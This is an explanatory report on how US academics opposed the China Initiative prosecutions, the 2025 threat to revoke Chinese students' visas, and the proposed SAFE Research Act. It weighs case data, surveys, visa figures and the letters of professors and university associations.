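# US academics' defence of open science against restrictions aimed at China

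## Open research in US policy and the opposition to the China Initiative

In this dispute, open science means research that scientists publish freely and carry out with colleagues and students of any nationality. Since 2018 the US government has tried to restrict it where China is involved. Prosecutors charged professors who had not disclosed Chinese posts or grants, the State Department announced in 2025 that it would revoke Chinese students' visas, and House members proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal research money to people with ties to China. Professors, university presidents and scientific societies have opposed these steps, arguing largely that openness keeps American science ahead.

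US academics who defend open research take as their baseline a Cold War directive, the Reagan White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. It said the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work, and it had to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant.

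Eastern Bloc governments were then acquiring American technology for their militaries. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, accepted that much of this technology had reached the Soviet Union but found that little of it had come through universities and open publication. The White House (1985) presented the directive as a response to fears that efforts to stop these transfers would also stifle scientific exchange.

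Universities like the rule in NSDD-189 because it is simple. Research is either classified or open, and open research needs no check on who takes part. COGR, an association of research universities, interprets the rule this way. But the ban on other restrictions has an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can add restrictions by law. The directive also doesn't cover what scientists must tell funding agencies about foreign employers, which was the issue in most of the China Initiative's cases against academics.

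### From espionage to grant forms

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and to protect critical infrastructure. It justified the initiative partly by saying that 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. House appropriators repeated both figures in a passage that Senator Hirono's office (2024) reproduced.

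Universities hold few trade secrets, since most of what their scientists find is on its way to a journal. What investigators did find there was professors who had left Chinese contracts, grants or posts off federal forms. Someone in that position could face several charges:

- Wire fraud, for sending off a grant application that hid a foreign tie. Prosecutors have to prove intent to defraud.
- False statements to a federal agency or agent. The falsehood has to be material, meaning capable of affecting a government decision.
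- Failure to report a foreign bank account, or income from abroad.
- Trade-secret theft or economic espionage under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which prosecutors hardly ever used against academics.

All but the last of these make up what the department called research-integrity cases.

Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. Yu (2024) recounts in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* that prosecutors claimed he had not sufficiently disclosed his ties to China in grant applications, and charged him with wire fraud, with not reporting a bank account he held abroad and with lying to a federal agent. Andrew Lelling, then the US attorney in Boston, publicly questioned Chen's loyalty, which Wu (2021) found telling because the case was officially about fraud and false statements. The court dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022. The government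 had admitted that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

Anming Hu's case reached a jury. Prosecutors said that Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, had concealed a Chinese post when he applied for NASA money. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred the use of NASA money for bilateral cooperation with China without special certification. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Dawn's *Stanford professors urge US to end Trump-era programme looking for Chinese spies* (2021) reported that the judge did so because prosecutors had produced no evidence that Hu meant to defraud the government.

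Other cases ended in convictions, including those of Song Guo Zheng and Charles Lieber, neither of whom was charged with theft. Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State, admitted falsifying applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to hide his connections to more than five Chinese universities, and received 37 months in prison. Agents had arrested him in Alaska on his way to China with two laptops and three phones. *Nothing to See Here*, published in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, used this detail against the programme's critics. Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, had a paid contract with a university in Wuhan. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of making false statements and of tax and bank-reporting offences.

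Real theft also occurred in research institutions. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, stole trade secrets while working in laboratories at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, the sort of case the programme's founders had in mind. *Lack of moral character* (Razdan, 2026) reports that the government has since taken away their US citizenship.

### How many cases, and against whom

The fullest public count of China Initiative cases comes from a database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao built for MIT Technology Review and published in December 2021. They found 77 cases and 148 defendants. Close to 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned research integrity. There were no research-integrity cases in 2018, but they made up about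 half of the new cases in 2020. According to The Wire China's summary of the same data, prosecutors indicted some 20 US-based academics and formally accused only one of stealing secrets.

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case, so the journalists had to decide what to include in these figures. The department's web page was an incomplete record because, as Wu noted, officials removed the case of Qing Wang, a Cleveland Clinic researcher, after its dismissal and never listed Chen's. The conviction rate is also lower than it would be if it covered only people who stood trial, because many cases were still open in late 2021 and some defendants, particularly hackers, were in China and out of reach.

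*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study in the Cardozo Law Review that sorted defendants by name, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards, so the shift began years before the programme. A later study of cases under the Act from 1996 to 2020, for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, found that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China. MIT Technology Review called this far below the officials' figures. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 80 percent figure covers only economic espionage, which by definition involves a foreign government, while the Committee of 100 also counted ordinary trade-secret theft. Even so, most of the trade-secret cases since 1996 probably did not involve a Chinese beneficiary,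 which the department's publicity did not make clear.

### The letters of 2019 and 2021

Academics objected well before the acquittals. In June 2019 Rafael Reif, then president of MIT, wrote to the campus that researchers of Chinese background now felt under suspicion because of their ethnicity, but acknowledged that a few might have acted in bad faith. That September, 60 scientific and engineering organisations asked federal science officials to weigh security measures against the openness that research needs. The American Association of University Professors and 21 other groups also joined a statement that year, released by the writers' organisation PEN America, after reports that the FBI had urged universities to monitor students and scholars from Chinese state-affiliated institutions. At this stage they were all asking for balance rather than an end to the programme.

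On 8 September 2021, 177 Stanford professors from more than 40 departments asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to end the China Initiative. Reichman printed their letter in full in *Stanford Professors Urge End to US Government's "China Initiative"*. Another 140 at Berkeley signed, and hundreds elsewhere followed. The same month, the American Physical Society sent its *APS Letter About DOJ's China Initiative and Suggested Reforms* on behalf of more than 50,000 members. The society wanted the programme to continue under another name, with its resources moved to cases of espionage and theft.

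The Stanford signatories wrote that a researcher's connections with China were often enough to start an investigation, without evidence of wrongdoing. They pointed to an agent's affidavit against Chen, which listed refereeing and writing recommendation letters among his dealings with China, though every professor does both. The physicists called for a review of past cases for racial bias, and for compensation to help rebuild the careers of people who had not been convicted.

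The Stanford Review replied that a programme against one country's espionage will naturally look at people connected to that country. That is a fair answer to the raw 90 percent figure, but it explains another finding less well. The Committee of 100 study also found, as MIT Technology Review reported, that defendants of Chinese heritage were significantly less likely than others to be convicted. If prosecutors had applied the same standard of evidence to everyone, conviction rates should have been roughly equal, however many Chinese spies there were. Defendants who never came to trial could account for some of the gap, so it suggests but does not prove that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against people of Chinese heritage.

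The Stanford professors objected that most of the academic prosecutions concerned undisclosed foreign posts or funding, and that the Justice Department was wrong to present these as threats to national security. The physicists argued that an unintentional omission was a matter for the university or the funding agency, and not generally a crime. Gorski and Toomey (2021) developed the legal argument for the Committee of 100, citing the cases of Hu and Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, as examples of prosecutors turning employment disputes into crimes. The outcome of Tao's case later supported their argument. A jury convicted him in 2022, but the trial judge threw out the fraud counts, and in 2024 an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction because his false statement on a university form had not been material to any federal funding decision.

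The Stanford Review objected that Beijing uses undisclosed posts to build networks it can later tap for information. That may be so, and it is a good reason to require disclosure and to punish people who lie, as Zheng did. It is less convincing as a defence of the prosecutions, because courts try individuals, and in most of the academic cases the government did not try to show that anyone had used the defendant to get information.

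Signatories in both camps argued that fear would drive scientists away and keep others from coming. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate and former energy secretary, told Reuters that the country had enjoyed a "brain gain for half a century" and asked whether it wanted to throw that away. Even The Stanford Review considered this the strongest of the professors' arguments, but it proposed explaining the programme better.

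In their letter, the Stanford professors acknowledged that state-sanctioned intellectual property theft and economic espionage by China were important problems, and accepted that failures to disclose foreign posts or funding also needed attention. The American Physical Society went further. It accepted that foreign entities make systematic efforts to build covert relationships with US researchers, supported federal action against those efforts, and called an undisclosed conflict of commitment a breach of scientific integrity. Unlike the Stanford professors, it also proposed procedures for handling disclosure problems: a limited period in which researchers could correct old disclosures, and a protocol for returning purely administrative cases to institutions.

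### Why the Justice Department ended it

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, announced the end of the China Initiative. He did not concede that the prosecutions had been biased. In Olsen (2022), *Countering Nation-State Threats*, he said that genuine security concerns had driven the Justice Department's actions. He cited four recent espionage prosecutions and thefts ranging from semiconductor technology to seeds, and agreed with the FBI director that the threat from China's government was more brazen than ever.

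Olsen gave two reasons for ending the initiative. He said that grouping cases under a China label had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, which alienated communities whose help it needed. He also wanted a single programme to cover Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, because those countries were also active.

The new rules mattered more to professors than the initiative's name. Olsen's division in Washington would now supervise academic cases and examine the evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national or economic security before deciding whether criminal charges were the right remedy. Researchers who voluntarily corrected past omissions would have a strong argument against prosecution. These changes were close to what the physicists had asked for, and they addressed nearly every point in the argument that prosecution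 was the wrong tool. Olsen conceded much less to critics on racial bias, and nobody received compensation.

### Evidence of harm

The best-known evidence on talent is *Caught in the crossfire*, a survey by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin, Ju Li and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they would avoid applying for more.

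A survey of fears cannot show how many people will act on them, because thinking about leaving is much easier than moving a laboratory and a family. This survey also has no baseline from before 2018 and no comparison group of other immigrant scientists, and people with reason to be afraid may have been more likely to respond. Anti-Asian violence during the pandemic was frightening the same people at the same time. The survey does show that fear was widespread among established faculty, most of whom had never been approached by a prosecutor.

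To study behaviour, the same team traced the institutional addresses on millions of papers and found a steady rise in scientists of Chinese origin moving from the United States back to China. China's growing research budgets would also produce a steady rise, so it is unclear how much the China Initiative contributed.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang used a stronger design in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, published in the same journal in 2024. They studied the NIH's inquiries into foreign ties, which began in 2018 and ran alongside the prosecutions. Using the publications of more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021, they compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After 2018, scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially on measures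 that accounted for the impact of their papers. The decline was larger in fields with more NIH money and more joint work with China.

Because both groups collaborated abroad, a general drop in international work cannot explain the result. The pandemic could explain part of it for 2020 and 2021, since China's borders stayed closed longer than most. The study measures the effect of NIH inquiries and the atmosphere around them, so it cannot isolate the effect of the Justice Department's prosecutions. It is still decent evidence that investigating people over ties to China reduces American scientific output somewhat. Neither side has produced a usable figure to show whether the investigations prevented losses worth more than that.

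### Attempts to revive the programme

House Republicans began trying to revive the China Initiative soon after it ended. In material for the 2024 spending bill, appropriators called its closure "deeply irresponsible" and directed the Justice Department to set up a new office to counter Chinese espionage in business and academia. House Report 118-582, which accompanied the 2025 spending bill, contained a similar instruction. In September 2024 the House passed H.R. 1398, which would have created a "CCP Initiative", named for the Chinese Communist Party. Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, opposed the bill as a rehash of the Trump programme (Congressional Record, 2024). The Senate never passed the bill.

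Stanford faculty (2024) wrote to congressional leaders on 8 October to oppose both measures. The physicists Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, who had organised the 2021 letter, also led this one. Stanford organisers were also behind the later faculty letter on the SAFE Research Act. The faculty again accepted the need to protect the country from espionage and illicit technology transfer. Their new material came from a 2024 National Academies report, which had called the China Initiative "highly problematic" for its focus on fundamental research and had found that the United States gained scientific talent on net between 2012 and 2018 but had been losing ground since. They also claimed that driving talent away risks far more damage than any plausible loss to espionage. They may be right, but they did not estimate either.

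In a 2025 policy brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies urged the Justice Department to restart the China Initiative, citing FBI accusations that five Chinese students at the University of Michigan had spied on a military camp. It granted that recent cases did not appear to be part of a larger campaign. That September the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, directed the department to restore the initiative's policies. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter opposing this instruction, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026), and negotiators dropped it before the final vote in January 2026.

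A separate bill, H.R. 1468, is still pending. The House Judiciary Committee approved this successor to H.R. 1398 by 14 votes to 9 on 26 March 2026, and it reached the House calendar on 15 June. The *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a six-year CCP Initiative and keep it separate from any other programme against hostile states, which would undo Olsen's merger. The initiative's criminal priorities are trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Grant forms are not mentioned, but this offers limited reassurance because the 2018 programme started from much the same list.

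The bill would also require a strategy on "nontraditional collectors", including researchers in laboratories and universities. The definition covers anyone outside the intelligence profession who collects sensitive technologies and information on behalf of, "or for the benefit of", a foreign government. The attorney general would have to report each year on ten subjects, including drones and China's use of AI for theft, but not failed prosecutions or effects on American research. In late August 2026 the bill was still awaiting a floor vote, according to the bill tracker Modern Action, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

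Prosecutors do not need a statute to open investigations, however. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had helped to defend Chen, described a large increase in inquiries into researchers with links to China and called it a "China Initiative 2.0" (Seth, 2026). The scale is hard to check from outside, because Fisher defends such researchers for a living and said that most of the inquiries had not led to charges. The cases that have surfaced tend to concern biological samples and junior researchers. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher at Indiana University pleaded guilty to smuggling *E. coli* DNA in a package labelled as women's underwear, according to the Department of Justice. In Michigan, prosecutors accused three Chinese scientists of helping a colleague to smuggle biological materials, which White (2026) reported were mostly tiny, harmless worms. The prosecutors dropped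 the charges after China's government intervened.

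## The threat to revoke Chinese students' visas, 2025 to 2026

Prosecutors had charged only a small number of academics under the China Initiative, but the visa policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced on 28 May 2025 could have affected more than a quarter of a million people. In a two-sentence statement, printed in full in National Law Review's *State Department Issues 'Put America First, Not China' Visa Statement* (2025), Rubio said the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those who had ties to the Communist Party or were working in "critical fields". Officials would also scrutinise every new application from mainland China and Hong Kong more closely.

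The word "including" left the scope unclear. Rubio could have meant only the two groups in the statement, or every Chinese student, with those groups as examples. A senior official quoted in Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025) confirmed that the order applied to all Chinese students. When reporters pressed Tammy Bruce, the State Department's spokesperson, the next day, she would not say what counted as a party connection, name a critical field or estimate how many students would lose their visas. She said that "critical fields" could mean many things and that the people making the decisions would settle the meaning (U.S. State Department, *Department Press Briefing*, 2025).

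According to News From The States, the United States had more than 277,000 Chinese students in 2023–24, nearly a quarter of all its foreign students and down from about 289,000 the year before. Many studied subjects that officials might well have called critical. *Visa revocations for Chinese citizens could affect nearly one in four* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, cited a Georgetown estimate that 59 percent of Chinese graduate students in the United States were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). At MIT, more than one graduate student in ten came from China or Hong Kong.

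Bruce justified the policy by saying that the Chinese Communist Party exploited American universities and stole research to build up its military, gather intelligence and silence critics. Another official told Axios that many Chinese students had come solely to steal intellectual property for Beijing. Neither offered a figure or a case. The government already had a narrower tool, a 2020 proclamation by President Trump that bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to institutions connected to China's military (Ambrose 2025, *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students*). So the case for Rubio's policy depended on a threat from students the proclamation did not cover.

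Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that every Chinese student is an agent of the Chinese Communist Party whether they like it or not, because Beijing debriefs those who return and can threaten the families of those who don't. Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who had co-chaired a national roundtable on research security, accepted in testimony that spring that Beijing could go after any student's family. But she knew of no evidence that the United States had lost any significant scientific information this way. Her answer isn't conclusive, because successful coercion would be hard to detect. Still, if coercion were routine among 277,000 Chinese students, more cases would probably have come to light in court.

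### Who objected, and to what

The first organised protest by scholars was a petition to Rubio dated 6 June 2025. Han counted 731 signatories in *Over 700 American scholars of China urge Marco Rubio to pause visa*, including well-known China specialists such as Andrew Nathan of Columbia and Barry Naughton of the University of California San Diego. The petition describes its signatories as scholars and experts on China, but the list in Georgetown Center for Asian Law's *Petition to Secretary Rubio* (2025) also includes dozens of engineers, biologists and medical staff from the University of Michigan, and a speech pathologist. Steven Kivelson, who had helped to organise the Stanford letters against the China Initiative, signed, as did Ruixue Jia, who co-wrote the 2024 study of scientists with collaborators in China.

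The China specialists were well qualified to judge whether officials could single out students with meaningful party connections. They wrote that this would be hard because virtually every Chinese citizen has a connection through a school principal, a boss or a local official, and that many young members join the party to advance their careers. A consular officer who took Rubio's words literally could therefore refuse almost any Chinese student.

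Their other arguments were about American interests. Most Chinese doctoral graduates stay and do research in the United States, they wrote, and revocations would send trained people home just as Beijing was stepping up its recruitment. They also cited the $43.8 billion that foreign students contributed to the American economy in 2023–24, a figure for all nationalities. They argued that students who see a free press and open politics take that experience home with them, though they admitted this is hard to measure. They asked Rubio to reconsider, and to hold off until the government had consulted people inside and outside government.

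The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) objected to the policy as discriminatory, calling it an escalation in xenophobic rhetoric that targeted students by national origin and field of study. On 13 June it and three other groups sent Rubio the *Student Visa Revocation Coalition Letter* (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2025) on behalf of 64 organisations. The letter asked the State Department to halt the policy but accepted that the country must protect itself against legitimate threats.

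Universities mostly spoke through their associations. The American Council on Education and 36 other groups told Rubio in a letter that they were "alarmed" that the government would revoke the visas of students it had already vetted. Most of the letter, however, concerned the worldwide pause in student visa interviews, which the State Department had ordered the day before Rubio's announcement. The associations also stressed that they had worked closely with the first Trump administration on the 2020 proclamation and wanted thorough vetting to continue.

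Individual university leaders tended to speak about foreign students in general. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, told graduates on 29 May that MIT would not be MIT without its international students, while a spokesperson told The Tech that the institute was "deeply concerned" about Chinese students' visas. Rice University's *Rice Update* mentioned Chinese students in one sentence of a message about everyone from abroad. The director of the international students' office at the University of Illinois was more direct, writing to students from China and Hong Kong and calling the announcement "deeply unsettling". In 2019, by contrast, MIT's then president had written to the whole campus about suspicion of Chinese colleagues. By 2025 universities were also fighting over research funding and the legal status of students of many nationalities, which may be why their leaders spoke more broadly.

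The American Physical Society also kept to policies affecting foreign students in general. In September it opposed a plan to limit how long all foreign students could stay, and in October it led a court brief, described in AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, against the government's termination of foreign students' records.

### Trump's reversal

The threat began to fade within days. On 30 May Trump said foreign students were "going to be OK", which Shi reported as adding to the confusion. On 5 June, the day before the petition, he called it an honour to have Chinese students. On 11 June he posted that they would keep their access to American universities as part of a pending trade agreement with Beijing, and APS News' *Chinese students to retain visas; National Academies seeks to cut red tape* (2025) reported this as an apparent retreat from Rubio's plan.

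The academics probably deserve little of the credit. Trump's change of tone came before the petition, and the senior official who spoke to Axios in May had already linked the visas to the trade talks, saying "Everything is connected." That link also weakens the security argument, because a government that believed many of these students were thieves would be unlikely to let them stay in return for a deal on tariffs.

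By late summer Trump was promising to admit 600,000 Chinese students. When supporters objected, he said that a ban would be insulting and that the students helped smaller American colleges, according to the Russian-language site hronika.info (2025). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) put 600,000 at roughly double the current number and reported Trump's warning that halving foreign enrolment could destroy the whole university system. His points about smaller colleges and enrolment are the universities' own financial arguments, but he did not take up their argument about research.

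It is not known how many Chinese students lost their visas because of the announcement. The State Department revoked more than 6,000 student visas in 2025, but that figure covers all nationalities. Minding the Campus (2025) listed the grounds as crimes such as assault and burglary, and alleged support for terrorism. A senior official said that every revocation was made on one of those two grounds. If that is true, no visa was revoked for studying a critical field. Bruce had said in May that the department does not release such numbers. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students*, an entry in a public log of immigration measures, lists the announcement as a final policy but records no later step to carry it out.

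A broader restriction followed a year later. On 16 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a rule that would limit foreign students' stays to four years. Since 1978 they have been able to stay for as long as their studies last. *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the government said the change would combat visa fraud and strengthen national security, and that legal experts condemned it. The rule applies to students from every country, but it would most affect doctoral students in the sciences, because their degrees often take longer than four years and they would have to apply for an extension midway. The American Physical Society's *Letter from APS leadership* (2025) had warned that the proposal would severely harm American science. A court has since issued an order against the rule, so its future is uncertain.

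In a televised address on the evening of the announcement, Trump accused China of meddling in American elections. The Fox News opinion piece *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026) urged the president to withdraw the welcome to Chinese students and sharply cut their visas.

### Visas and enrolment

Far fewer Chinese students received US visas in 2025, according to State Department counts, despite the president's statements. The summer months matter most because new students apply then. The Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, counted 40,034 student visas for Chinese nationals from May to August 2025, down from 61,075 in the same months of 2024, as reported in The College Fix's *Indian, Chinese student visas cut in half under Trump* (2026). BUILA's *China, India account for 60% of all year-on-year F-1 visa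 declines* gives figures for May alone, and NAFSA, the association of international educators, gives summer figures for all nationalities. Alexander's *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (2026), quoting Inside Higher Ed, gives figures for the whole year.

| Change in student visas from 2024 to 2025 | China | India | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | −15% | −41% | −22% |
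| May to August | −34% | −62% | −36% |
| Whole year | −28% | −57% | −23% |

The figures for India and the world make it doubtful that Rubio's threat caused the fall in visas for Chinese students. Visas for Indians fell about twice as steeply, although nobody had threatened Indian students as a group, and the summer drop for China was about the same as the drop for the world. Consulates everywhere stopped scheduling interviews for about four weeks from 27 May and then began checking applicants' social media accounts, which probably explains much of the decline. May's figures are mostly for visas that consulates issued before Rubio spoke. Chinese interest was also weakening before then, partly because Beijing had been investing in its own universities, as WUTC (2025) reported. The threat may well have deterred some people, but these figures don't show how many.

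Enrolment has fallen less than the number of visas issued, since students already in the country usually don't need new ones. In autumn 2025 a survey of more than 800 colleges found 17 percent fewer new foreign students than a year before, according to Higher Ed Dive. The autumn 2026 survey found total foreign enrolment down 9 percent and new foreign students down 15 percent. Both surveys cover all foreign students, so neither shows how Chinese enrolment changed.

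### Whether Chinese students become American researchers

Much of the academics' case depends on whether Chinese students stay in the United States after they graduate. Risch's worry about what students take home with them applies to most of them if most leave, but if most stay, the United States gains scientists whose schooling China paid for.

Most Chinese students who finish a doctorate in the United States stay in the country. Zuber told Congress that about 80 percent of those who earned STEM doctorates were still there ten years later. Ambrose traced the figure to a 2021 National Science Foundation study, so these people graduated in about 2011 or earlier. The petition's figure of roughly 90 percent comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers recorded where people who had earned doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were living in early 2017. The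 Georgetown Center for Asian Law's copy of the petition also cites a 2020 analysis in which more than 91 percent of Chinese PhDs in artificial intelligence stayed for at least five years.

All of these figures are old. Most of the graduates had settled in the United States before the China Initiative began, and a student who arrives now faces a different choice. A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. That is a high figure given the prosecutions and the pandemic in those years. But these researchers were successful and had established careers, and the sample can't include anyone who decided not to come.

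People who want tighter limits can cite a study of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned, which Zegart and Johnston saw as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China.

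These findings are consistent with the stay rates because the researchers studied different groups. The stay rates cover people who earned American doctorates, most of whom stayed in the United States. A study of a company's staff in China includes only people who never left or who returned, so it misses the much larger number who went to work for American employers.

The effect of excluding Chinese students depends on where they would go instead. Suppose that 100 Chinese students take American doctorates and 80 of them stay. China gets back 20 people with American training. If the United States had turned all 100 away and they had studied at home, China would have 100 people with Chinese training. Exclusion would leave China worse off only if each returnee were worth more than five scientists trained at home, or more than ten at a stay rate of 90 percent. Some of the 100 would go to Britain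 or Singapore instead, which lowers the break-even ratio, but the United States would still lose its 80. A team that had mostly trained in China built DeepSeek's models, which competed with American ones. This is a reason to doubt that a returnee is worth anywhere near five scientists trained at home.

This calculation works for doctoral students, but the stay rates above don't cover the undergraduates and master's students who are also among the 277,000. The petition's case for undergraduates was mainly their tuition fees. The calculation also omits theft. One student who copies a sensitive design could do more harm than a high stay rate makes up for, and could do it without moving back to China. That is a good reason to vet individuals and to keep some people out of some laboratories. MIT, for example, already refuses postdoctoral researchers from the seven Chinese universities with the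 closest military ties, a limit that Zuber called sensible.

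## Proposed bans on federally funded work with China, 2025 to 2026

MIT's self-imposed limit on postdoctoral researchers covers seven universities. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed a much wider restriction, the SAFE Research Act. The act, set out in Moolenaar (2025), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, would have cut off federal grants to American scientists because of the people they worked with. The House passed it on 10 September as part of its annual defence bill.

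Moolenaar based his case on his committee's investigations into Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners, joint institutes with military ties and federal money for Chinese graduate students. He said such collaborations strengthened China's military at the expense of American taxpayers (Zhang, 2025, *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties*).

### What the SAFE Research Act would have done

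The Act would have barred federal agencies from giving science or engineering awards to university researchers if they or their research collaborators were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". Affiliations from the previous five years would also have counted, unless they ended within 90 days of the Act becoming law. The Act set no fine, but researchers would have lost access to grants, and most university laboratories can't survive for long without them.

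"Affiliation" meant any partnership, agreement, or research or teaching relationship, including a guest professorship. A hostile foreign entity was one linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that met any of three tests:

- It was on one of twelve US government lists. These sanctions lists serve different purposes. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports, for example, while one of the Treasury's lists freezes assets. The Act would have made each of them a ban on joint research.
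- It was subject to the "jurisdiction or influence" of one of the four governments and did or supported certain kinds of work, such as defence, surveillance or the development of critical technologies.
- It took part in one of those governments' talent recruitment programmes, or had done so in the past ten years.

Every university in China is under the jurisdiction of the Chinese government, so the second test depends on what the university does. Most large ones do some research on critical technologies. The Act didn't require anyone to publish a list of institutions that met this test, so professors would have had to guess which ones did.

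Suppose the Act had become law at the end of 2025. An American chemist published a paper in June 2024 with a former doctoral student who now teaches at a Chinese university, and applies for a federal grant in January 2027.

1. The chemist has to disclose the former student as a collaborator, because they wrote a paper together in the past five years. The chemist also has to disclose any trip to China, any conference there and any gift from there, whatever its value.
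2. The agency decides whether the university is hostile. If it is on a list, the answer is yes. If not, a university with a big engineering school would probably still meet the second test, while a small teachers' college might not.
3. If the university is hostile, the agency has to refuse the grant. The 90-day grace period doesn't help, because the tie in question is the student's job, which the chemist can't end.
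4. The agency's head, or an official of at least assistant secretary rank, can grant a waiver, but only if it serves national security. That is a hard case to make for most chemistry.

Without a waiver, the chemist would probably have to wait until June 2029, when the paper is five years old. Even that date is uncertain, because the Act defined a "covered research collaborator" by what two people had done together in the previous five years, but the ban itself used only the word "collaborator" and gave no time limit.

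Scientists who did get a grant would have faced limits for five years after it ended. The chemist could have published freely but would have needed written permission from a senior official to share unpublished results or "expertise" with the former student. A university would also have lost all its Pentagon funding over a single partnership with a hostile entity.

BioCentury (2025) gave a cancer study as an example of work the Act would stop. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities had analysed 8,575 tumours to find new targets for immunotherapy. The example doesn't quite fit, because the Act covered awards to people at universities and the institute's scientists are government employees. But university scientists doing the same work on a federal grant could well have lost their funding.

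### The letters against the Act, and its removal

In mid-October 2025 the presidents of the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) asked the armed services committees to strike the Act. They objected that the House had never debated it properly, that it clashed with disclosure rules Congress had already passed, and that agencies were losing the staff who would have to enforce it. They also wrote that it would apply to agreements with any university in China. The text did not go that far, but its tests were loose enough that a cautious university lawyer might have read it that way.

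Their main security argument was that working with Chinese scientists shows Americans where China is ahead, so ending those ties would put a "blindfold" on the United States. They also quoted the Pentagon's own guidance from August 2025 that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh" any security gained by controlling fundamental research. They accepted that national security required a ban on some kinds of joint work.

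The Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF) warned the committees that vague definitions invited biased enforcement, mostly against scientists of Chinese descent. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out that the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in a 2022 law. More than 750 faculty members and researchers at 210 institutions signed a letter led by Peter Michelson and Steven Kivelson, the Stanford physicists behind the letters on the China Initiative. Scholarly publishers also wrote to Congress.

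Negotiators dropped the Act from the final defence bill in December. AASF's *Victory for American Research* (2025) thanked Congress "for listening" and praised the 750 signatories, but a campaign group's thanks are weak evidence of why negotiators dropped the Act. The Senate had passed its own version of the bill without the Act, with support from both parties. Negotiators also cut two other limits on Pentagon-funded researchers and universities, one of which came from the Senate, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

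The final bill kept a narrower limit. Section 215 extended for a year a provision that discourages the Pentagon from funding fundamental research done with certain Chinese and Russian institutions, but allows waivers. AAU had lobbied for it. So the universities' associations already supported restricting work with named institutions, and they disagreed with Moolenaar about how many institutions to restrict and who should decide.

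### The committee's reply to the universities

Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China (2026), answered its critics at length in *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, which examined how NASA enforces the Wolf Amendment. The amendment also covers the White House science office and allows exceptions only if Congress authorises the work or the FBI certifies that it poses no security risk. The committee found fewer than 50 certifications since 2011, but hundreds of papers from the past decade that credited NASA support and appeared to come from bilateral work with Chinese institutions. It called these potential violations because some papers may only have used NASA's public data.

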